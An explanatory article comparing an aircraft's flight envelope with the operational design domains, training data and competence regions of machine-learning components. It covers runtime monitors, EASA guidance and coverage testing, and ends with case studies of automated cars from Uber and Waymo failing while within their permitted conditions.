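# Defining where a learned system is competent, compared with the flight envelope of an aircraft

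## What a flight envelope is, and what a learned system has instead

A flight envelope is the region of airspeed, altitude and load factor within which engineers have shown that an aircraft flies safely. Pilots learn it as a set of speeds and load limits, and on modern airliners the flight computers help enforce it. Engineers who put machine learning into aircraft, cars and robots would like something similar for the learned part. If a neural network had an envelope, an instrument could detect when the network left it, and a simpler system could take over.

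A learned system, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to examples rather than from rules written by engineers, has no single region like a flight envelope. It has three regions that only partly overlap: the operating conditions that people specify for it, the inputs its training data cover, and the inputs it handles correctly, which nobody can list in advance. A system can therefore fail under permitted conditions, even on inputs much like its training data.

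### The speed and load diagram

The load factor is the lift on an aircraft divided by its weight. It is 1 in straight and level flight, which pilots write as 1 g, and higher in a turn or a pull-up. A level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, so a 60° bank requires 2 g.

The wing can produce only so much lift before it stalls, meaning the airflow separates from its upper surface and the lift drops abruptly. The structure can carry only so much load before it bends permanently. Engineers draw both limits on one chart, called the V–n or Vg diagram, with airspeed along the bottom and load factor up the side.

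The stall limit follows from a short formula. Lift grows with the square of the airspeed. At the level-flight stall speed Vs the wing's greatest lift just equals the weight, so at any other speed V the greatest load factor is

n = (V / Vs)²

AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, illustrates the formula with an aircraft that stalls at 46 knots and can therefore reach 3.8 g at 90 knots.

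A light aircraft might stall at 60 knots and have a structural limit of 3.8 g, the limit that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives in its handbook for pilots for the "normal" category, which excludes aerobatics. At 60 knots the wing can produce only 1 g, so the pilot has no room to manoeuvre. At 90 knots it can produce (90/60)², or 2.25 g, enough for a level turn at a bank of about 64°. If the pilot pulls harder than that, the wing stalls and produces no extra lift.

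The stall limit and the structural limit meet at 60 × √3.8, about 117 knots, which pilots call the manoeuvring speed. Below this speed, the wing stalls before it can overload the structure, but above it a hard pull can do damage. At 140 knots, for example, the wing could produce 5.4 g. Regulations require the structure to carry one and a half times the limit load without failing, which is 5.7 g in this example, although parts of it may bend before the load gets that high.

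The diagram's right edge is the never-exceed speed, and its lower edge is a smaller load limit, −1.52 g in the normal category. Each diagram applies to one altitude. A separate chart of speed against altitude shows how the minimum speed rises as the air thins, and the maximum altitude the aircraft can reach.

### Why the envelope works as a trigger

Instruments can measure both of the diagram's coordinates in flight, although many training aircraft carry no accelerometer, and the FAA handbook expects their pilots to judge load from the pressure of the seat. Engineers derive the boundaries from physics they understood before the aircraft flew, then confirm them with tests. Embry-Riddle's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a university textbook chapter, describes how engineers mount a complete airframe in a rig on the ground and load it as the air would. Flight tests cover the speeds. Because lift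 varies smoothly with speed, engineers can also infer a good deal about 100 knots from tests at 90 and 110.

Pilots can also see how much margin they have left. At 90 knots in a 60° bank, the example aircraft carries 2 g of the 2.25 g available. Its stall speed in that turn has risen to 60 × √2, or about 85 knots, so it is flying 5 knots above the stall. Angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is an even better measure of this margin. A given wing configuration stalls at one critical angle, between about 16° and 20° depending on the design. According to the FAA, that angle does not change with weight, bank angle, temperature or air density. An angle-of-attack indicator therefore shows the distance to the stall directly, while a speed reading needs correction.

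The boundary on the speed and load diagram moves with the aircraft's weight and with ice. The FAA safety notice *V Speed Review* points out that the manoeuvring speed falls as the aircraft gets lighter. If the example aircraft flies at 80% of the weight for which its diagram holds, it stalls at about 54 knots and its two limits meet at about 105. A pilot at 110 knots who relied on the original 117 would expect the stall to protect the structure, but the wing could reach 4.2 g. Ice moves the boundary the other way. According to the FAA handbook, 0.8 millimetres of ice on the upper wing reduces lift by 25%. If the example aircraft's maximum lift fell by that much, it could reach only 1.7 g at 90 knots, and its level stall speed would rise to about 69 knots.

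Damage is harder to allow for because the diagram does not show an airframe's history. Repeated overloading weakens metal in ways that a preflight inspection may miss, and the part can then fail during normal flying. The FAA handbook is also inconsistent about gusts. It says in one passage that no combination of manoeuvre and gust can cause damage below the manoeuvring speed, but warns in another that gusts can exceed the load limits at any speed. Embry-Riddle takes the more cautious view that the manoeuvring speed protects against abrupt control inputs but does not guarantee protection against severe gusts.

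On fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, envelope protection software enforces the limits automatically. It calculates the boundary, adds a margin, and either blocks the part of a command that would cross it or makes the controls harder to move. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with full envelope protection. Boeing designed its 777 so that crews can override the limits by applying more force to the controls.

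Envelope protection depends on its sensors. In 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447. The computers switched to a control mode without stall protection, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. A firm limit can also block a maneuver the crew needs. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 recovered from a near-vertical dive by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit. The pull damaged the tail but saved the aircraft. Protection software would have blocked it, though Airbus has replied that its software would have prevented the dive.

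### Three regions in place of one

The input to a network that reads camera images can't be described by a short list of coordinates. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, and no physical law determines which combinations the network handles well. The network can also succeed on one image and fail on a very similar one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) that an attacker can make a network fail with changes that a person would not notice.

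For a learned system, people can write down an operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions under which a system or component is meant to work. The term comes from road vehicles. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition from that field, which includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of particular road features. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency adapted the term for aviation, and its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) applies the idea to the single learned component. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from that component's data rather than from driving scenarios, as road engineers do.

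The training distribution is the probability distribution that a model's training examples came from. Developers have only those examples, not the distribution itself. The examples reflect what someone collected or simulated, which may differ from the conditions that the operational design domain (ODD) permits.

The competence region is the set of inputs on which a particular model does its task correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls this the model's scope. Two networks trained for the same task on the same data will probably have different competence regions if their weights differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "scope" differently, counting an input as in scope when the network's internal representation contains the features its answer is known to depend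 on. Engineers can check for those features without knowing the right answer, but their presence is only a proxy for correctness.

A factory example shows how the three differ. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, describes a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Domain experts wrote its ODD as limits on image brightness and on the piece's rotation (up to 30° either way) and displacement (up to 5 millimetres). Suppose (this part is invented) that the training photographs came from an older camera on a loose mount, in a well-lit hall. The model might then behave as follows.

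| Photograph | Within the ODD? | Typical of the training data? | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece level, light dim but permitted | Yes | No | No |
| Piece turned 40°, as the loose mount often left it | No | Yes | No |
| Piece displaced by 8 mm, further than any in training | No | No | Yes |
| Piece level, good light, hairline crack | Yes | Yes | No |

The dim photograph, the tilted one and the displaced one each lie in exactly one region. The hairline crack is the most troublesome of the four, because neither checking the written conditions nor comparing the image with the training data would give any reason to distrust the answer. A model can fail this way even on its own training examples. Guérin and colleagues worked with an image classifier that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*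 (2025) describes a rare traffic sign that appears in a few training images but that the model never learns, because the developers tune it for the best overall score.

Dario and colleagues draw the regions more neatly, with both the training distribution and the competence region inside the ODD. Developers are supposed to collect data that match the ODD, and nobody should use the model outside it. Dario and colleagues add that in theory the ODD and the training distribution need not be related, and their experiment supports this.

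The task was to find the runway in an image from a landing aircraft. The operational design domain (ODD) resembles a flight envelope in that it limits six measurable quantities: the distance to the runway, the vertical and lateral angles of the approach path, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. It also includes conditions such as clear daylight. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in a public training set fell within the six ranges. The researchers discarded the rest, trained a small detector, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of runways absent from its training data. By a strict standard for how closely the detector had to outline the runway, it made an error on about 20% of the test images.

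Their results also make it possible to compare error rates inside and outside the six ranges, which they do not report. The detector erred on about 20% of the images inside the ranges and about 22% of those outside. Crossing the written boundary hardly changed the error rate, whereas an aircraft that crosses its stall boundary loses lift at once. The images outside the ranges were still ordinary synthetic pictures of landings, and pictures from much further outside might well have produced more errors. Even so, six well-chosen, measurable coordinates were not enough to identify where this network worked.

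The borders of these regions are not equally easy to determine. People define the border of the ODD in writing, and sensors can check it wherever they supply the relevant quantities. The border of the training distribution is blurred. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs step by step, they found no natural point at which the photographs stopped belonging to the distribution. The competence region matters most for safety, but no instrument measures it. Drawing its border would require the right answer for every possible input, and anyone who had those answers would not need the model.

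An aircraft also has written limits, tested conditions and an actual strength. Its designers understand the forces involved and add a margin, so they can keep the written limits within the tested conditions, and the tested conditions within what the structure can bear. Nothing comparable ensures that a network's competence region contains its operational design domain (ODD).

### Monitors and fallbacks

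An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. The two most important kinds are covariate shift and novel classes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answers stay the same, as when brighter lamps light the same welds. A novel class is a kind of object for which the model has no correct label. For example, if a weld-inspection model can only label images "sound" or "defective" and someone puts a rivet under the camera, both labels are wrong. A model often still works under covariate shift, but a novel class always lies outside its competence region.

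A monitor is a component that runs beside a model and accepts or rejects its output. When it rejects an output, a fallback takes over, which can be a simpler controller, a set procedure or a person. The fallback might be a human inspector in the factory or, on a landing aircraft, a crew that breaks off the approach. Rejection helps only if the fallback is ready and safe at that moment, which is easier to arrange on a factory floor than in an aircraft a few hundred feet above a runway.

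An OOD detector is a monitor meant to reject inputs from outside the training distribution. Dario and colleagues built a simple one for the runway task. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, edge content and entropy (roughly, visual complexity), and rejects the image if any of these is at the extremes of the training data. They added artificial fog of medium severity to the test images. The detector rejected about 79% of them, although the runway network still gave the right answer on about 74%.

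A failure detector is a monitor meant to reject outputs that are likely to be wrong or to make the task fail. It can use the model's confidence, its internal activity, or the agreement between successive answers. The detector in the runway study compared values from the network's last layer with those recorded during correct detections. The same calculation can serve in an OOD monitor or a failure detector, but the two differ in their purpose and in what their designers count as a success. Dario and colleagues reserve the name OOD monitor for methods that don't use the model's internals, while Guérin and colleagues apply the distinction only to how one evaluates a monitor.

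### How to score a monitor

Scoring a monitor requires a definition of a bad case. A bad case is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input for an OOD detector, and a wrong output or failed task for a failure detector. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor rejects. Precision is the share of its rejections that are bad cases. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it rejects. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one.

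The runway study gives numbers for the first three. The network erred on 202 of every 1,000 ordinary test images. Dario and colleagues ran an ODD check, an OOD detector and a failure detector in sequence. Together these rejected 408 images, of which the network had got 97 wrong and 311 right. As an error detector, the combination has a recall of 48%, a precision of 24% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. Rejecting images at random would give a precision of 20%. The failure detector alone rejected 106 images, 40 of them errors, for a higher precision of 38% but a lower recall of 20%. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many good outputs are not yet fit for safety-critical use.

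Recall and false alarms both depend on the threshold, the score above which the monitor rejects a case. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also rejects more good ones. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. Suppose a monitor gives two bad cases scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three good cases scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a bad and a good case, the bad case scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

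A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because AUROC does not depend on how rare bad inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is bad, and the chosen threshold gives a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor will raise more than fifty false alarms for every bad input it catches.

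## A take-off function specified by its operational design domain

Aviation engineers derive the operational design domain (ODD) of a learned component from the conditions they already specified for the whole aircraft. Kaakai and colleagues work through this derivation for a hypothetical function that an aircraft uses only during take-off. In their example, an input can satisfy every limit in the ODD and still be one the model should never have received.

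### From the aircraft to the model

The derivation starts from the aircraft's operational domain, the foreseeable conditions in which it must do its job. In the example, this is a flight envelope with two parameters, altitude and Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air). Real operational domains also include parameters for the weather, the aircraft's attitude, and the health of its systems, such as whether a function must keep working after a sensor fails.

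Engineers allocate the take-off part of this domain to a machine-learning component, which contains the learned model and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The component's ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The developers have too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model for them, so they restrict the model's ODD to altitudes of 0 feet and above. For take-offs from lower airports, the component must still keep the inputs away from the model and hand the task to another function as a fallback.

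In service, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Kaakai and colleagues see two possible explanations. The designers may have intended the function only for other aircraft, in which case the limit is right, or they may have overlooked a requirement, in which case the ODD should extend to perhaps Mach 0.5. The flight data look the same in both cases. An ODD records an intention, so only a decision about what the function is for can determine which explanation is right.

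### Placing data points in the example

Kaakai and colleagues sort data by their position relative to an ODD. Nominal points lie in its interior. An edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit, and a corner case has two or more. (Their formal definition of a corner case requires only one, which would make every edge case also a corner case, but all their examples have two.) An outlier lies outside the ODD. Because the model and the component have different ODDs, the same point can belong to a different category for each.

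| Mach number and altitude | For the model | For the component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Nominal | Nominal |
| 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0.4 at 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Corner case |
| 0.5 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier, until the engineers extend the ODD to Mach 0.5 |
| 0 at 15,000 ft | Outlier | Outlier |

The last point has both parameters at their limits, but no airport has a runway at 15,000 feet. Kaakai and colleagues call it an infeasible corner case and exclude that corner from the ODD. All these labels refer to the written limits, so an outlier in this sense is not necessarily an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

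Two more categories cover points that lie inside the limits but do not belong there. One is the inlier, which falls inside the limits because of a data error. Suppose an aircraft is flying at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet, well above the take-off region, and a scaling mistake turns the altitude into 2,000 feet. The input now looks like an ordinary take-off, so the model produces a control value for the wrong altitude. A range check will accept the input, but comparing it with an independent altitude sensor could expose the mistake.

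The other category is novelty. A novelty point satisfies every parameter on the list, but the list is missing a parameter that matters. Novelty points are unrelated to novel classes, despite the similar name.

### The parameter nobody listed

The missing parameter in the example is air temperature. Kaakai and colleagues place a novelty point at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, well within both limits. The developers collected the training data in cooler air, and the model responds as if the aircraft were at Mach 0.225. The size of this shift is only illustrative, because Mach number at a given airspeed is inversely proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature, and warming alone would have to raise that temperature by almost 80% to produce the shift.

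The same problem arises in a more realistic case, where the function uses altitude and Mach number to estimate how much runway an aircraft still needs. Suppose two take-offs have the same altitude and Mach number, but one is at 0 °C and the other at 35 °C. At equal pressure the warmer air is about 11% less dense, which reduces engine thrust and lift, so the second aircraft needs more runway. The model receives the same inputs both times and gives the same estimate, which must be wrong for at least one take-off. A monitor that receives only those inputs cannot distinguish the take-offs, so it has to accept both or reject both.

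The cargo aircraft pose a milder problem than the hot day, when nothing triggers the fallback. A take-off at Mach 0.45 is outside a written limit, so a simple range check detects it and the fallback takes over. If the limit was too narrow, the operator loses the use of the function for a while.

Kaakai and colleagues argue that novelty may be undetectable in operation, because engineers who could detect it would already have put the relevant feature on the list. That is slightly too strong, since an aircraft may well carry a thermometer even if its engineers don't know that this particular model depends on temperature. A check on the output can sometimes help if the wrong answer falls outside the plausible range. Otherwise, engineers have to search thoroughly for parameters during development, then revise the ODD when tests or service records reveal one they missed.

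### What European guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same two levels, an operational domain for the system and an ODD for the learned component. According to EASA, engineers already record operating conditions for the aircraft, but these records are not formal or detailed enough to guide the choice of training data. EASA's guidance covers models that finish learning before approval and do not change afterwards.

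EASA's definition of an ODD includes the distribution of each parameter as well as its range, so two take-off functions with the same altitude limits would have different ODDs if one served mostly coastal airports and the other mostly mountain ones. The range of one parameter may also depend on the value of another, as it does at the missing corner of the take-off region.

EASA asks developers to define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the aircraft's operational domain where they can. The test data should cover the whole ODD. In operation, the system should monitor both whether its inputs stay within the specified ranges and distributions and whether its outputs stay within set bounds of performance and confidence. It should also warn the user of unsafe conditions early enough to act. EASA leaves the methods to developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based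 Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a procedure for deriving an ODD from a description of the intended operation.

These requests are not yet binding rules. EASA describes its 2024 concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. A formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025, with detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act. The trade publication AIN expected a second proposal during 2026 (*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). EASA (2026) prepared a list of its recent work for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The list contains no second proposal, but it includes a proposed third issue of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. EASA accepted comments on that draft until 12 August.

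SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, alongside the regulation. Kaakai and colleagues developed their categories for this standard. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) set a deadline of mid-September 2025 for comments on the draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but it is unclear whether the committee met that date. EUROCAE also plans a supporting document for June 2027.

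### A monitor tested in flight

The German Aerospace Center has built an ODD monitor and tested it on a six-rotor drone, which stood in for an air taxi approaching a landing site (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*). A neural network searched images from a downward-facing camera for people, whose presence should stop the landing. The test used mannequins in place of people.

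As in the take-off example, the researchers gave the learned component narrower limits than the aircraft's. They based these limits on the available training data and their own judgement, and built a sub-monitor for each limit.

| Quantity | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the people detector | What the sub-monitor measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0–100 m | 20–50 m | Satellite-navigation altitude minus the terrain height on a stored map |
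| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s | Velocity from the flight controller |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | The aircraft's attitude |
| Position | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | Satellite-navigation position |

Each limit protects the detector from a change in the images. People occupy fewer pixels from higher up, speed blurs them, and a tilted camera shows them from a different angle. The zones keep the background similar to the training images, since a detector trained on people in fields may not find them in a street. The sub-monitors measure these causes only indirectly. The one for camera angle relies on the aircraft's attitude, so it would not detect a camera that had slipped on its mount.

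A separate OOD detector compared the brightness, colour saturation, entropy and edge content of the pictures with those of the training pictures. Dario and colleagues used the same four properties on runway images. The system was meant to rely on the people detector only when both monitors accepted the input. During the tests, it displayed the monitors' results on the operator's video feed and had no control over the aircraft.

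The drone made twelve flights in October 2022 and took 6,993 pictures. The researchers labelled a random 587 of them, which contained 684 mannequins. Over all flights, the people detector found mannequins with a recall of 0.51 and a precision of 0.74. On the pictures taken within the ODD, its recall rose to 0.87 and its precision to 0.96.

This difference is much larger than in the runway study, where the network erred almost equally often on both sides of the written boundary. The choice of flights probably explains much of it. The drone flew at 80 metres on one flight and with the camera tilted by 45° on two others, so many of the excluded pictures came from far outside the limits. The results show that the monitor can screen out such pictures, but not that the detector begins to fail at 50 metres. Torens and colleagues do not report how many correct detections the monitor would have discarded.

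The detector still missed about one mannequin in eight inside the ODD. An air taxi could hover and take more pictures, since the network can process up to 15 a second. More pictures help less when the misses have a common cause, such as grey clothing against grey concrete.

On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so the flight plan met all three limits. The fault resembles a novelty point, because the ODD had no parameter for lens sharpness. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. Only the edge measure cleanly separated the pictures, with values of at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. The OOD detector could therefore catch a fault that the ODD monitor would miss, but the researchers had chosen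 this fault themselves and already had a measure that responds to blur.

### Covering many conditions at once

EASA asks for test data that cover the whole ODD. The data should be representative, reflecting how often conditions occur, and complete, leaving no relevant combination of conditions untested. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure completeness. The method divides the range of each parameter into bins, and each combination of bins forms a cell. A cell counts as covered if at least one test scenario falls in it, and the data are complete when they cover every relevant cell.

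The number of cells grows quickly. Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its ODD has five parameters:

- the height difference between the two aircraft (100 bins)
- the vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft (32 bins)
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft (32 bins)
- the time until they are closest (60 bins)
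- the previous advice (9 values)

Together these make about 55 million cells. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by leaving out the previous advice.

They then removed cells that they considered harmless. The pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, and a near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically. So t seconds before the closest point, a near collision is possible only if the height difference is at most 100 + 3,200 × t/60 feet. At six seconds, this limit is 420 feet. They removed every cell above the limit, as well as encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

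The existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier studies, covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells. The method discards more than two thirds of those 6,455 as harmless, and the remaining 2,001 are only 2.6% of all the cells it keeps. Nobody had designed the earlier studies for coverage. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

The claim by Stefani and colleagues that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination depends on their assumptions. Even a full grid would contain no encounter with a climbing or descending intruder. Removing diverging encounters is also questionable. Two aircraft moving apart stay safe only if the network's advice does not send the pilot back towards the other aircraft's altitude, so a test for bad advice should include such cases.

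Completeness can also conflict with representativeness, since filling every rare cell makes rare conditions look common. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) recommends checking representativeness first, because any data added to correct the distribution would invalidate an earlier completeness check. However, added data cannot empty a cell that was already covered. The more serious risk is that filling gaps distorts the distribution, so engineers should check the distribution again afterward.

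Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. A cell in their grid spans 30 feet of height difference, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second of time. One scenario is enough to cover a cell, even if the network gives the wrong advice in that scenario. A correct answer at one point also does not guarantee a correct answer elsewhere in the cell. A grid also cannot reveal a parameter that nobody listed. The developers of the take-off function could fill every cell of Mach number and altitude with winter take-offs and report complete coverage with no data from hot days.

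Developers can use an operational design domain (ODD) to state what a function is for and to decide which data to collect, and sensors can check whether the system is within the ODD's limits. Staying within those limits does not establish that the model is correct, and road vehicles have had accidents while every written condition was met.

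## Road vehicles that failed inside their permitted conditions

Automated cars have failed at ordinary driving tasks while apparently within their operational design domain (ODD). For each event below, it helps to ask whether the car was inside its ODD, whether its training data probably contained similar scenes, whether it did its task, and whether a monitor would have raised an alarm. Investigators seldom describe training data, so the answers about it are inferences, as are the answers about monitors the cars did not have.

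### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the automated driving system was in control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

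The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. It assigned each object a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it would normally predict that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
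|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
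| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions it could not calculate which way she was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When the classification stayed the same for long enough, the system predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would, although she was walking across it the whole time.

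The software also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The system recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, but its braking limits made that impossible, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a video, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as contributing factors.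 It estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking hard as late as about two seconds before the impact.

Uber allowed tests at up to 45 mph on mapped urban and rural routes, excluding highways, in any weather except heavy rain and snow. It did not restrict lighting conditions. The car was on a mapped route at just under 45 mph, on a dry road with street lights, so a monitor checking these limits would not have detected a violation.

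The training data probably included people crossing away from crosswalks, because Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators said they occasionally encountered such pedestrians. People pushing bicycles across the road at night may have been much rarer. We therefore can't tell from the report whether an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would have accepted or rejected the scene.

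A failure detector that compared successive classifications would have been more likely to catch the error, because the object's assigned class kept changing. An alarm around the third change, about 3.8 seconds before impact, would have left the operator less than two seconds to look up and brake. But such a detector would probably also react to many harmless objects that are hard to classify at a distance, and Uber was already delaying braking to avoid false alarms.

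After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation, the revised system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Part of the original failure came from hand-written rules, so a car's competence region depends on the whole driving system, including the conventional software around its learned parts.

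### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, driverless robotaxis run by Waymo repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin. Waymo explained one cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

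Waymo's software is designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicts other road users' intentions. In some encounters, the software then classified the waiting Waymo car as obstructing the school bus and drove it on to clear the road. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and traced the first known event to 22 September. It linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.

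The filing does not mention the ODD, but these were public streets on which Waymo ran its normal service, so the cars were presumably inside it. School buses were familiar too. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The data may still have had gaps. Waymo met the Austin school district in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions", as Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

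The August release changed the competence region while the streets, the weather and the buses stayed the same. A check on ODD limits would have accepted the same scenes before and after the release. An OOD detector that used only camera images would have accepted them too, unless the buses had been unfamiliar all along. A failure detector might have flagged a correctly stopped car that was about to drive on while the bus still displayed its signals, but only if its designers had thought to include that check.

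The update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus in clear, dry daylight and asked a remote worker, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Stopping to ask for help is what a good monitor should make a car do, but here the fallback gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account in March.

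In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the update, according to a Reuters report, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, and nearly a year had passed since, so this does not show that the rate rose. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

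### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent requests for remote workers to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed, according to a Reuters report (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, carried by Cyprus Mail in 2026).

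Waymo cars waited in intersections with their hazard lights on. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted the company's chief executive that one was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, and Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit (2026). City hearings later produced counts of nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site summarizing an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

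A single dark traffic signal was probably within the ODD, since Waymo had designed a procedure for it, and probably in the training data as well. The power cut was unusual mainly in its scale. Although most crossings succeeded, the fleet as a whole failed to keep moving. An OOD detector might not have flagged any of the intersections, because each car encountered them one at a time.

The cars raised alarms, but too many did so at the same time. Suppose remote workers can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 300. If a power cut triples the number to 900, 300 requests remain unanswered after the first hour, and a car that sends a request at that point waits half an hour. Testing the monitor on one car would not reveal this problem, because all the cars rely on the same remote workers. Stopping to wait is also unsafe in some places, such as the middle of an intersection.

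### Floods and closed freeway lanes

Waymo announced two further recalls in 2026. The first covers 3,791 vehicles with software that may let them slow down and then drive into standing water, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall (2026). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's letter on that recall (2026).

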